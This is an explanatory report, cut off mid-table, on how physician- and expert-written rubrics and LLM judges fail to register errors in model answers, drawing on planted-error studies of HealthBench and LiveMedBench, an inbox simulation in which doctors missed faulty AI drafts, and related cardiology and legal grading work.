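# Model errors that survive expert grading in medicine, law and mathematics

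## How expert rubric grading works and how an error gets through

Rubric grading scores free-form answers, such as medical advice, legal memos or mathematical proofs, against a written list of criteria. Examiners used it for essays long before language models existed. AI developers adopted it because an open-ended question can have many right answers, so a program can't check a response against an answer key, and it often takes professional training to see that a response is wrong. A doctor, lawyer or mathematician lists in advance what a good answer should contain and avoid, and assigns points to each item. Developers use the scores to rank language models and, increasingly, as rewards in training them.

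A high score shows that an answer met the items on the rubric, but the answer can still contain a mistake that would harm a patient, lose a case or invalidate a proof.

### From criteria to a score

Researchers call the list a rubric and each line a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which lead to one overall mark, from analytic rubrics, in which the grader decides each criterion separately. Analytic rubrics suit automation because a language model can check the criteria one at a time.

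HealthBench, a large medical example that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, consists of 5,000 multi-turn health conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model under test must answer. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians developed HealthBench's 48,562 unique criteria. *Dissecting HealthBench*, an analysis of the benchmark's clinical content, reports that these physicians were spread across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Both criteria come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,611 HealthBench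 questions to test the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. In that sample, the median question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria were penalties.

The physicians write the criteria, but in routine use they do not apply them. An LLM judge does, meaning a language model that stands in for the human grader; HealthBench's standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The judge reads the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns one verdict, met or not met. It repeats this for every criterion. The score of the answer is then

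score = (sum of the points of all criteria met, penalties included) ÷ (sum of all positive points available)

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria, worth 10, 7 and 5 points. An answer that meets the first and third earns 15 of 22 points, or 68%. Now change one number so that the answer recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. If no criterion mentions the dose, the judge still marks the same two criteria as met, and the score is still 68%. If the physician had thought to include an 8-point penalty for a wrong dose, the changed answer would have scored 7 of 22, or 32%.

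Penalties appear only in the numerator, so a single conversation can score below zero. HealthBench takes the plain average of the conversation scores and clips it to between 0 and 1. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes how LiveMedBench, a set of 2,756 clinical cases, instead applies the floor of 0 to each case separately. Once an answer's score has fallen to zero, a further dangerous mistake does not lower it.

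*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) finds that law has moved towards the same design. Since 2025, the leading legal benchmarks have had experts write or seed a rubric for each task and a language model check answers against it. Writing the rubrics takes a lot of expert time. One Chinese benchmark of legal practice tasks needed about three expert hours per item, including the rubric. In *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), the rubric for a single type of task, summarizing the documents of a legal case, took more than ten. In mathematics, the equivalent of a rubric is a marking scheme that allots points to the steps of a proof.

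Nagl notes that under German examination law, a point scheme is an aid from which the examiner may depart. An examiner who finds a ruinous mistake that the scheme does not list can still lower the mark. The HealthBench formula does not allow this, and an LLM judge that can return only "met" or "not met" has no way to lower the score for such a mistake.

### Uncovered, overlooked and outweighed errors

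An error can survive grading in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

An uncovered error is one that no criterion covers, such as the tenfold dose above. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hundredfold dose that leaves the score unchanged. In law, a memo might cite a nonexistent court decision while its rubric lists only the issues the memo should address. In mathematics, a false lemma will not lower the score if the scheme gives points for reaching the right final value.

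Rubrics leave such gaps because their writers haven't seen the answer. The writers can list what a good answer should say and a few mistakes they expect, but a model can add almost anything. A test in *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, 2026) fits this explanation. HealthBench scores dropped sharply when sentences of an answer were turned into their opposites, and far less when irrelevant sentences were added. Irrelevant sentences are not necessarily false, so the test shows how weakly scores respond to additions in general and does not count errors.

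The same limit applies to penalties. Agnoli and colleagues found that 22.2% of the Google summaries for which the physicians' rubric had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim contained that claim. This figure counts only the harms that a physician had thought of.

Dixit and Hosseini used five language models to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with 525 clinician conversations and an average of just over two criteria for each. In 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of the models flagged a missing criterion for something the prompt implied. This percentage is a rough indication at best, because no clinician checked the labels and the models agreed only weakly on where the faults lay. Still, with about two criteria per conversation, many gaps are to be expected. Dixit and Hosseini note that having a physician write a criterion may guarantee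 that it is clinically correct, but not that the whole rubric measures what it should.

An overlooked error is one the grader was asked to look for, or was free to report, but did not notice. For example, a mathematician reads "clearly" and accepts a step that fails when n = 2. A lawyer checking whether a cited statute supports the argument does not open the statute, so misses that parliament has repealed it. A doctor asked to confirm the dosing advice does not notice that the answer says 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg, and marks the criterion as met.

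A catch-all criterion, such as "contains no factual errors", covers the wrong dose in principle, but the grader still has to find the error without help and can overlook it. Farrow and colleagues argue that generic criteria leave the judge working much as it would with no rubric.

An outweighed error is one that the grader noticed but that barely changed the final score or verdict. On a medical rubric with 60 positive points, for example, a long answer might earn 50 and lose 8 for a dangerous drug interaction, leaving 42/60, or 70%. It would still rank above a shorter answer that contains nothing dangerous and earns 40, or 67%. In a benchmark that averages 5,000 such conversations, the 8-point loss lowers the overall score by less than three thousandths of a percentage point. A legal memo can lose only two points for overlooking the deadline to sue, even though missing that deadline would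 have ended the client's claim. A proof with a fatal gap may keep most of its marks for the parts around the gap.

A single criterion can also hide what an answer missed or got wrong. Some physicians write items of the form "at least one of the following", which give full credit if the answer satisfies any one branch. Dixit and Hosseini split 219 such items into their branches and found that in 52 of them the answer had satisfied exactly one. The physician may have intended this, and an unmet branch is often an omission rather than a mistake. But the item still gives full credit if the answer says something false on one of the other branches.

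Examiners have long declared some errors cardinal, meaning serious enough to fail a script alone, so that points earned elsewhere can't outweigh them. They disagree about which errors should count as cardinal. Nagl describes a Polish study by Karp and colleagues in which an LLM judge graded three model-written judgments for an exam for the public-procurement appeals board. The judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors. The sample is small, and it is unclear from the totals alone whether the judge missed the errors or noticed them but let points earned elsewhere outweigh them. Nobody tested whether a fixed deduction would have helped.

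### Why agreement between graders is not accuracy

Researchers who study grading rarely know the true number of errors in an answer. They usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how often graders give the same verdict on the same answer.

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure: the share of answers on which two graders coincide. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. Both call 6 of them abnormal and 11 normal, so they agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. Some of that agreement would arise even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

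kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term comes from multiplying the rates at which the two graders use each verdict and adding the products. One obstetrician called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then 0.33/0.48, or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

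Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer passes, as is usual with strong models. If two graders each pass 95% of answers, chance alone makes them agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. An observed agreement of 91% sounds excellent, but it gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.05. With 1,000 answers, each grader fails 50, and 91% agreement means that they both fail only 5 of the same answers. Each grader passes 45 of the 50 answers that the other fails.

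For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from the graders' habits and random error, so a value of 1 means that the graders add no noise. Kappa and the intraclass correlation both depend on the set of answers. If the answers are all about equally good, both can be low even when the graders are just as careful.

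Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same set of essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for one professor marking alone, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging reduces the noise that differs between professors, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make. If a memo contains a false citation and none of the 17 checks it, their average grade will be stable but won't account for the error.

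Agreement between graders doesn't establish that their grades are accurate, even when it is measured with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Two graders who apply the same rubric flawlessly will have a kappa of 1, but neither will report an error that the rubric doesn't cover. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because one grader may be careful and the other careless. In a panel of three, a majority vote discards an error that only one member noticed.

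HealthBench's own validation can show whether the model judge applies a given criterion as a doctor would, but not what the list of criteria leaves out, because the physicians' verdicts concern 34 shared criteria. On a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues replicated the finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than physicians agree with each other. However, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

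### Four ways to count what graders missed

A catch rate is the share of real errors that a grader or grading procedure reports. To measure it, a researcher needs some information about the errors that does not come from the grades being tested. There are four main ways to get this information.

A researcher can plant an error in an answer and count how often graders report it or mark the answer down. This gives a catch rate for that kind of error, but does not show how often models make it on their own.

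Another option is to build answers at known quality levels and check whether the grades put them in the right order. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 legal tasks and three quality levels. Practising attorneys graded the answers either with rubrics or by pairwise comparison, choosing the better of two answers. This design shows whether a grading method ranks better work above worse, but not which errors the graders saw, especially since, as Nagl points out, the three levels differed in every respect at once.

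In independent re-grading, a second expert grades the same answers without seeing the first grades, because seeing them would bias the second expert towards them. This method needs no artificial answers and can expose errors that the first grader overlooked, but not errors that both graders missed.

Mathematics also has machine-checked proofs, in which someone translates an argument into a formal language and a program verifies every step. A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it matches the original problem or that the written proof the grader read was sound before translation.

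## Planted errors that physician-written rubrics did not register

Farrow and colleagues tested how often errors lower an answer's score under medical rubrics. They took answers written by a language model, made one clinically important detail wrong in each, and graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The altered answer scored lower than the original in 31.1% of pairs on HealthBench and 7.0% on HealthBench Professional.

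### Planting one error per answer

Farrow and colleagues took the answers from three benchmarks. They sampled 500 conversations from HealthBench and 585 English cases from LiveMedBench, and used all 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional, which are real queries from clinicians about patient care, paperwork and medical evidence.

A small language model, not physicians, wrote the rubrics in *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026). It worked from cases on online forums where verified physicians had replied to a question. The model first gave each case a theme, such as emergency referral, then discarded any of the physician's advice that didn't fit the theme and turned the rest into about six criteria. In an emergency case, for example, it dropped long-term dietary advice, so the rubric can't register a mistake about diet. Two physicians checked whether the criteria for 50 of the cases were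 accurate and relevant, but that does not show what the rubrics left out.

OpenAI's o3 answered the questions. Farrow and colleagues removed refusals, as well as LiveMedBench answers that already scored so low that an error could not cost them anything. The rest went through five steps:

1. Two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, independently decided which of 13 types of error an answer could carry. An answer that gives no doses, for instance, can't carry a dosage error. Both models had to agree.
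2. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main runs, inserted exactly one error. If the answer stated the same value twice, the model changed it in both places so that the answer didn't contradict itself.
3. A program checked the size of the edit. A dosage error could replace at most six tokens, which are words or parts of words.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that the error was of the right type, read naturally and could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. If it rejected an edit, it explained what to fix.
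5. The benchmark's usual LLM judge scored the original and the altered answer separately. This was GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional.

The procedure produced 6,344 pairs. The rubric counted as having registered an error if the altered answer scored lower than the original.

The 13 error types include dosage errors, which give a wrong amount, frequency or duration. A threshold error changes a cut-off value, such as the potassium level at which a patient needs emergency assessment. Under-triage makes the advice less urgent than it should be, and over-triage makes it more urgent. Evidence fabrication adds an invented study or statistic.

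To find out whether the errors mattered, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 pairs, nine of each type, to a panel of five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two panel members reviewed each pair and said whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. The altered words were highlighted, so the exercise did not test whether the reviewers would have found the errors themselves.

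Reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of reviews, including all 18 reviews each for dosage errors, threshold errors and under-triage. In one pair, about a child's ear infection, the altered answer suggested aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Both reviewers objected, and one pointed to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition linked to aspirin in children. Reviewers were split on fabricated evidence. In an answer about hair transplants, an invented registry study supported a figure that was already correct, and reviewers disagreed about whether this would affect what the patient did.

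### A wrong steroid dose, criterion by criterion

One of the worked examples that Farrow and colleagues gave the error-inserting model changes only a drug dose. A 41-year-old with asthma has had a chest infection, now uses a reliever inhaler four times a day instead of twice a week, and woke up wheezing the night before. The original answer advises a patient who has a rescue pack to take "prednisolone 40 mg once daily in the morning for 5 days". The altered answer gives the dose as 5 mg.

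Five milligrams is too little to treat the flare. The answer also tells the patient to contact a doctor within 48 hours of starting the steroids, so the patient could spend two days believing the treatment is working while the asthma gets worse.

Suppose that the rubric for this question had the following six criteria. They are invented for illustration, but they follow HealthBench's format.

| Criterion | Points | Answer with 40 mg | Answer with 5 mg |
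|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes an asthma flare | 7 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to use the reliever inhaler | 5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends oral steroids if the patient has a rescue pack | 8 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that call for same-day care | 8 | Met | Met |
| Advises contacting a doctor within 48 hours | 5 | Met | Met |
| Tells the patient to stop the preventer inhaler | −7 | Not met | Not met |

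Both answers earn 33 of 33 points, and all the judge's verdicts in the last column are correct. The third criterion concerns the right drug but doesn't cover the dose.

### How often the score fell

On all three benchmarks, most pairs of answers tied. The two answers received the same score in 57.7% of pairs on HealthBench, 76.6% on LiveMedBench and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional.

On HealthBench, the altered answer scored lower in 31.1% of pairs and higher in 11.2%. The 31.1% probably overstates how many errors the rubrics registered, because LLM judges are somewhat inconsistent and a single changed verdict on an unrelated criterion is enough to break a tie. When Farrow and colleagues graded the same pairs again on another day, 13% of them moved between "lower", "equal" and "higher". If such noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, the rubrics registered only about 20% of the errors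 (31.1% minus 11.2%). This estimate is rough, because some of the increases may have a real cause. For example, an invented study could satisfy a criterion that asks for evidence.

The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the altered answer scored lower. The second column shows how often reviewers thought such an error could change the patient's care. The last column shows how many altered HealthBench answers had no question-specific criterion about the altered content.

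| Planted error | Reviewers: could change care | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional | No relevant criterion (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 35.9% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Treatment error | 94% | 60.5% | 38.0% | 14.2% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 22.7% | 23.3% | 47% |
| Over-triage | 72% | 46.6% | 24.2% | 7.3% | 47% |
| Omission | 94% | 33.6% | 16.9% | 9.6% | 35% |
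| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 23.8% | 12.1% | 41% |
| Overgeneralization | 67% | 20.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 64% |
| Dosage error | 100% | 19.9% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis | 72% | 19.0% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 80% |
| Evidence fabrication | 50% | 18.8% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 17.8% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 79% |
| Threshold error | 100% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 88% |

The thirteenth type, failing to ask for missing information, produced only six pairs on HealthBench, which is too few to interpret.

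Dosage and threshold errors are the most worrying types. Every reviewer thought these errors could change the patient's care, but HealthBench lowered the score for a wrong dose in only 19.9% of pairs and raised it in 11.6%. For a wrong threshold, it lowered the score in 15.8% and raised it in 12.3%. Farrow and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the rubrics' performance on these two types from chance on any of the three benchmarks.

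Planted errors were also less likely to lower the score when the answers came from better models. In a comparison that used a different model to insert the errors, they lowered the HealthBench score for 30.8% of pairs based on o3's answers and 46.7% of pairs based on answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model. o3's answers were more than twice as long, and errors in longer answers lowered the score less often, but length explained less than half of the difference. The rest is unexplained.

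No clinician checked that the original answers were free of errors, so the whole experiment shows only whether adding one more error made a difference. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own.

### Why the criterion has to name the fact

A judge's verdict on a criterion should change only if the altered fact affects whether the answer meets that criterion. The asthma answer meets "Recommends oral steroids" whether the dose is 5 mg or 40 mg, but it meets "Recommends 40 mg of prednisolone a day" only at 40 mg.

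To test this explanation, Farrow and colleagues had three language models label each question-specific HealthBench criterion as relevant or irrelevant to the planted error. By majority vote, only 8% of the pairs of criterion and error were relevant, and 66% of the altered answers had no relevant criterion. The share of answers without one was 24% for under-triage and 88% for threshold errors. A doctor who reads a question about chest pain can predict that a good answer should mention emergency care, but would find it much harder to predict which cut-off values the answer will quote.

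Paired AUROC measures how well each kind of criterion separated the two answers. Here it is the share of comparisons in which the original does better, plus half the share of ties. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. For dosage errors, relevant criteria reached 0.62, irrelevant ones 0.50, and generic criteria shared between many questions 0.51. For threshold errors, relevant criteria reached 0.64 and the other two kinds 0.50. These results rest on just 50 relevant criteria for doses and 34 for thresholds.

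Even 0.62 is a weak result, probably in part because a criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug. The steroid criterion in the asthma example would count as relevant, although it does not help find the wrong dose.

Longer rubrics did not reliably give the original answer a higher score than the altered one. HealthBench questions with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the additional score differences favored the altered answer about as often as the original. The paired AUROC for the whole score was 0.57 for the shortest rubrics, 0.64 for medium-length ones, and 0.60 for the longest.

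An earlier experiment in the same study had suggested this. It used MedHallu, a collection of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a plausible false one. On the 195 hardest questions, GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher in 51% of pairs when it applied 12 generic criteria, such as "medically accurate". With about 29 detailed criteria written for each question, it did so in 77%. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts cut this to 47% and raised ties from 4% to 39%.

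But specific criteria are unusually easy to write for MedHallu. The model that wrote them had access to the research abstract that the correct answer came from, so it could base them on the facts that would matter. A physician writing a HealthBench rubric doesn't know which facts those will be.

### What a different judge recovers

A planted error can also go undetected because the LLM judge misapplies a suitable criterion. Farrow and colleagues separated the two causes by changing only the judge while keeping the rubrics and 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers fixed.

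GPT-4.1 gave the altered answer a lower score in 30.8% of these pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.8% and GLM 5.2 in 40.9%. But GLM also gave the altered answer a higher score in 17.2% of pairs, compared with 8.6% for Gemini. Gemini separated the answers best overall, with a paired AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for GLM and 0.61 for GPT-4.1. A tie was the most common result for all three judges.

The effect of a better judge depended heavily on the type of error:

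| Planted error | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional diagnosis | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Missed contraindication | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Dosage error | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Threshold error | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Every column used the same rubrics, so GPT-4.1 was clearly part of the problem for additional diagnoses, although this row has only 41 pairs. Changing the judge made no difference for threshold errors. Most of those answers had no criterion that mentioned the threshold, and a better judge can't make up for a missing criterion. For dosage errors, the effect of changing the judge was somewhere in between.

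Pairs of judges also agreed less often on generic criteria (71% to 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.61) than on question-specific ones (88% to 91%, with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.82). Verdicts on generic criteria seem to depend more on what the judge knows and notices.

### Two remedies

Farrow and colleagues first tried telling the judge, GPT-4.1, which kinds of mistake to look for. They wrote a −7-point criterion for each of the 13 types and had the judge apply all of them to the original and altered HealthBench answers.

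The criterion for over-triage flagged 86.4% of the answers with that error, and the one for treatment errors flagged 61.8%. The criteria for dosage errors (30.8%) and threshold errors (16.7%) caught far fewer. Twelve of the 13 criteria flagged fewer than 2% of the unaltered answers. The other, for failing to ask for missing information, flagged about 45% of them and was useless for telling altered answers from unaltered ones.

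The best result was 90.6%, for fabricated evidence, but a further test cast doubt on it. Farrow and colleagues took 30 of the altered answers and replaced the invented study with a real one published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of them, sometimes on the ground that a study dated 2026 must be fictional because that year is in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it flagged 8 out of 10. GPT-4.1 seems to have been flagging any specific study it didn't recognize.

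The original rubrics had no criterion covering most of the wrong doses and thresholds. Even with a criterion that addressed them directly, GPT-4.1 missed 69% of the wrong doses and 83% of the wrong thresholds, so the fault now lay with the judge rather than the rubric. A rubric probably has to state the correct dose for a judge to catch a wrong one reliably.

The under-triage results support this. The new criterion flagged 43.6% of cases, while the physicians' own rubrics lowered the score in 72.8%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but physicians writing a criterion for one patient can specify what that patient should do, whereas a general criterion only describes a category of mistake.

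Generating criteria from medical sources can make them more specific without requiring physicians to write them all. *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (2026) takes this approach and reports that edits guided by its rubrics improved answer quality by 9.2%. Generating such rubrics still requires predicting which facts an answer will contain.

The second remedy is to fact-check every claim in an answer, which does not require anyone to anticipate the error. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, turned each into a Google search, and decided whether the results supported it. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. They left out errors of omission because a missing statement can't be looked up.

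The planted error was among the extracted claims in 88.7% of the altered answers, and the system found no support for 87.5% of those errors. Together, these rates mean it caught about 78% of the planted errors, which the rubrics had missed completely. But it also flagged 55.3% of the same passages before they were altered.

The useful signal is therefore the difference between the flag rates for altered and original passages, about 22 percentage points. For dosage errors, the system flagged 83% of the altered passages and 56% of the originals. For threshold errors, the rates were 61% and 53%, which is hardly a difference with only 36 pairs.

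Some of the flags on original answers may be correct, since nobody had verified those answers. Others arose because the instructions required the model to mark a claim as unsupported whenever the search results did not address it, even if the model would otherwise have rated it true. A better medical library might reduce these false alarms. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore, a more thorough fact-checking system, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

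### Criteria that bundle several demands

The faults described so far are mainly omissions, but Dixit and Hosseini looked at how the existing criteria are written. Their main judge, GPT-5.4, checked all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional for a set of known defects. It flagged 29.6% as bundling several demands that a grader could score separately, and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid, meaning that they grade the wrong thing, rest on a false assumption or are stricter than the question requires.

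These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Across five language models, the share of criteria flagged as bundled ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, with the main judge giving the highest figure. A majority of the models flagged 11.3% of criteria as bundled and 55.9% as misaligned or rigid. The models often disagreed about which criteria were defective, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the defect. They agreed much more on whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. A judge can apparently apply criteria consistently but still be unreliable at identifying which ones are defective.

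Researchers can test bundling more directly by rewriting a criterion and checking whether the score changes. Dixit and Hosseini took criteria containing "at least one of the following" or "all of the following", split each into its parts, and divided the points equally. The same judge then regraded the same answers.

Suppose a criterion worth 8 points lists four pieces of advice and is then split into four criteria worth 2 points each. If the original required at least one piece and an answer gives exactly one, the answer's score falls from 8 to 2. If the original required all four and an answer gives three, the answer's score rises from 0 to 6. Splitting should therefore lower scores for the first kind of criterion and raise them for the second. If the only change had been a stricter judge, scores for both kinds would have fallen.

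The results matched the prediction. In HealthBench Professional conversations with an "at least one" bundle, splitting it lowered the average score by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the answering model and the judge. In conversations with "all of" bundles, splitting them raised scores by 18.9 points. Many conversations have no bundles, and the two effects partly cancel out, so splitting every bundle lowered the overall scores of six models by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking. On LiveMedBench, the effects were below one point even in the affected cases.

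On a third benchmark, MentalHealthBench, splitting the bundles raised most models' scores instead. This collection of 1,215 mental health conversations uses many more penalties, and 53% of its "at least one" bundles deduct points, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. Splitting a penalty bundle reduces the deduction for an answer that makes only some of the listed errors. If a bundle deducts 8 points for making at least one of four harmful statements, an answer that makes one of them loses all 8 points before the split and 2 after it.

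Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors split bundled requirements into separate items and divide the points among them. This makes sense for most rewards, but dividing a penalty would make it much easier for points earned elsewhere to outweigh a single dangerous statement. Authors could avoid this by giving each separate penalty the full 8 points, although an answer with two harmful statements would then lose 16.

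## Doctors who checked AI drafts and sent the errors on

Most of the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted did not change the score, often because no criterion covered them. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients failed to correct about two thirds of the serious errors, even though they had no rubric to limit what they could object to.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

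Biro and colleagues published the simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each of them worked through 18 messages of the kind patients send through an online portal. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a significant error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

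- One draft misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One responded to a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with generic advice about stomach viruses.

The first two are false statements, which a reader can check against a drug list or a current guideline. The other two are harmful omissions, because each reply leaves out that the patient needs urgent care. The ketoacidosis draft also implies a wrong diagnosis, so it partly fits both categories, although each sentence in it could be true of stomach viruses.

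For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not correct it sufficiently, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The ketoacidosis was missed most often, and only five physicians flagged it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. That is about 53 misses out of a possible 80, so about 13 physicians must have missed each of the other three errors. A difference of two physicians could easily be chance, so the simulation doesn't show that omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

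Only one physician corrected all four errors. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits, and another four to eight edited it without fixing the error. Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% agreed that they were trustworthy.

### From editing to grading

The simulation tests what a qualified reader notices unaided. There was no rubric that could fail to cover an error, and no total score in which other merits could outweigh it, so the remaining explanation is that physicians overlooked the errors. However, the edits show only what physicians changed. Someone may have noticed the misspelled drug name and left it, assuming the patient would understand. It is much harder to believe that someone noticed the error in the case of the child with ketoacidosis and left it uncorrected.

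A physician editing drafts under a workload wants a reply that is good enough to send, whereas a grader's only task is to judge the answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians looking for errors in 100 AI-drafted replies reported at least one in 57 of them. The true number of errors was unknown, so this doesn't show what share the physicians caught, but it suggests that physicians object far more readily when their task is to find fault.

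Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance fell because most of the drafts were fine. The same probably applies to grading, since someone grading a strong model also reads mostly sound answers, often with a lower share of serious errors than the simulation's 4 in 18.

The small sample makes the numbers imprecise. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 43% to 82%. A bigger limitation is that the simulation included only four errors, so it can't show how often doctors catch medical errors in general. It does undermine the assumption that a qualified doctor will normally notice a serious error in a fluent AI answer.

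It also does not show how many errors reach real patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several live deployments in which clinicians initially used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one deployment, just 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI documentation tools, argues that published deployment studies measure time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors.

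### Cardiologists who could check the scans

A randomized trial from Stanford and Google seems more reassuring. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one alone and the other with AMIE's written assessment and a chat window for asking AMIE questions.

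The cardiologists using AMIE reported a clinically significant hallucination, meaning a claim with no basis in the record, in 7 of 107 cases (6.5%). O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists overseeing such a system identify most of its hallucinations.

The 6.5% can't support that conclusion, because it counts only the hallucinations that cardiologists noticed. If a cardiologist overlooked one, the case went into the 91.6% with no reported hallucination. Calculating a catch rate requires an independent count of AMIE's errors, which the trial's main results don't include. The reported figure would still be 6.5% if AMIE had produced significant hallucinations in 20 cases and the cardiologists had caught 35% of them, about the same share as in the inbox simulation.

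The trial's blinded comparison is better evidence. Subspecialists who didn't know which assessments had involved AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. Working with AMIE therefore seems to have reduced errors. But 14 assisted assessments still contained a clinically significant error, and the percentages don't show whether AMIE or the cardiologist introduced it. Each pair was also rated by only one subspecialist, who could have missed errors too.

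The cardiologists had several advantages over the primary care physicians. They had to produce their own assessment of the patient, not just approve a text, and they had to answer a question on the form about whether AMIE had hallucinated or missed anything. O'Sullivan and colleagues mention no time limit. The cardiologists could also consult the original heart scans and other test data, while AMIE had only written reports. In one case AMIE described excessive muscle ridges in the left ventricle that the imaging report did not mention, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, AMIE concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of heart function must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests.

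Access to the record can't explain the whole difference, since the signs of ketoacidosis were visible to the primary care physicians. Having to form an independent opinion may matter more, but neither study tested this.

### Catch rates when doctors look for an error

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) directly measured how often doctors catch errors. The test texts are exam-style cases and real hospital notes, each either correct or containing one planted error. Two doctors reviewed 569 texts between them, deciding whether each had an error and, if so, which sentence contained it.

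One doctor correctly judged whether a text contained an error in 79.6% of cases, and the other in 71.6%. The table shows how many of the faulty texts each doctor flagged and how often they also identified the sentence containing the error.

| Planted error | Doctor 1: flagged | Doctor 1: right sentence | Doctor 2: flagged | Doctor 2: right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
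| Management (next step in care) | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
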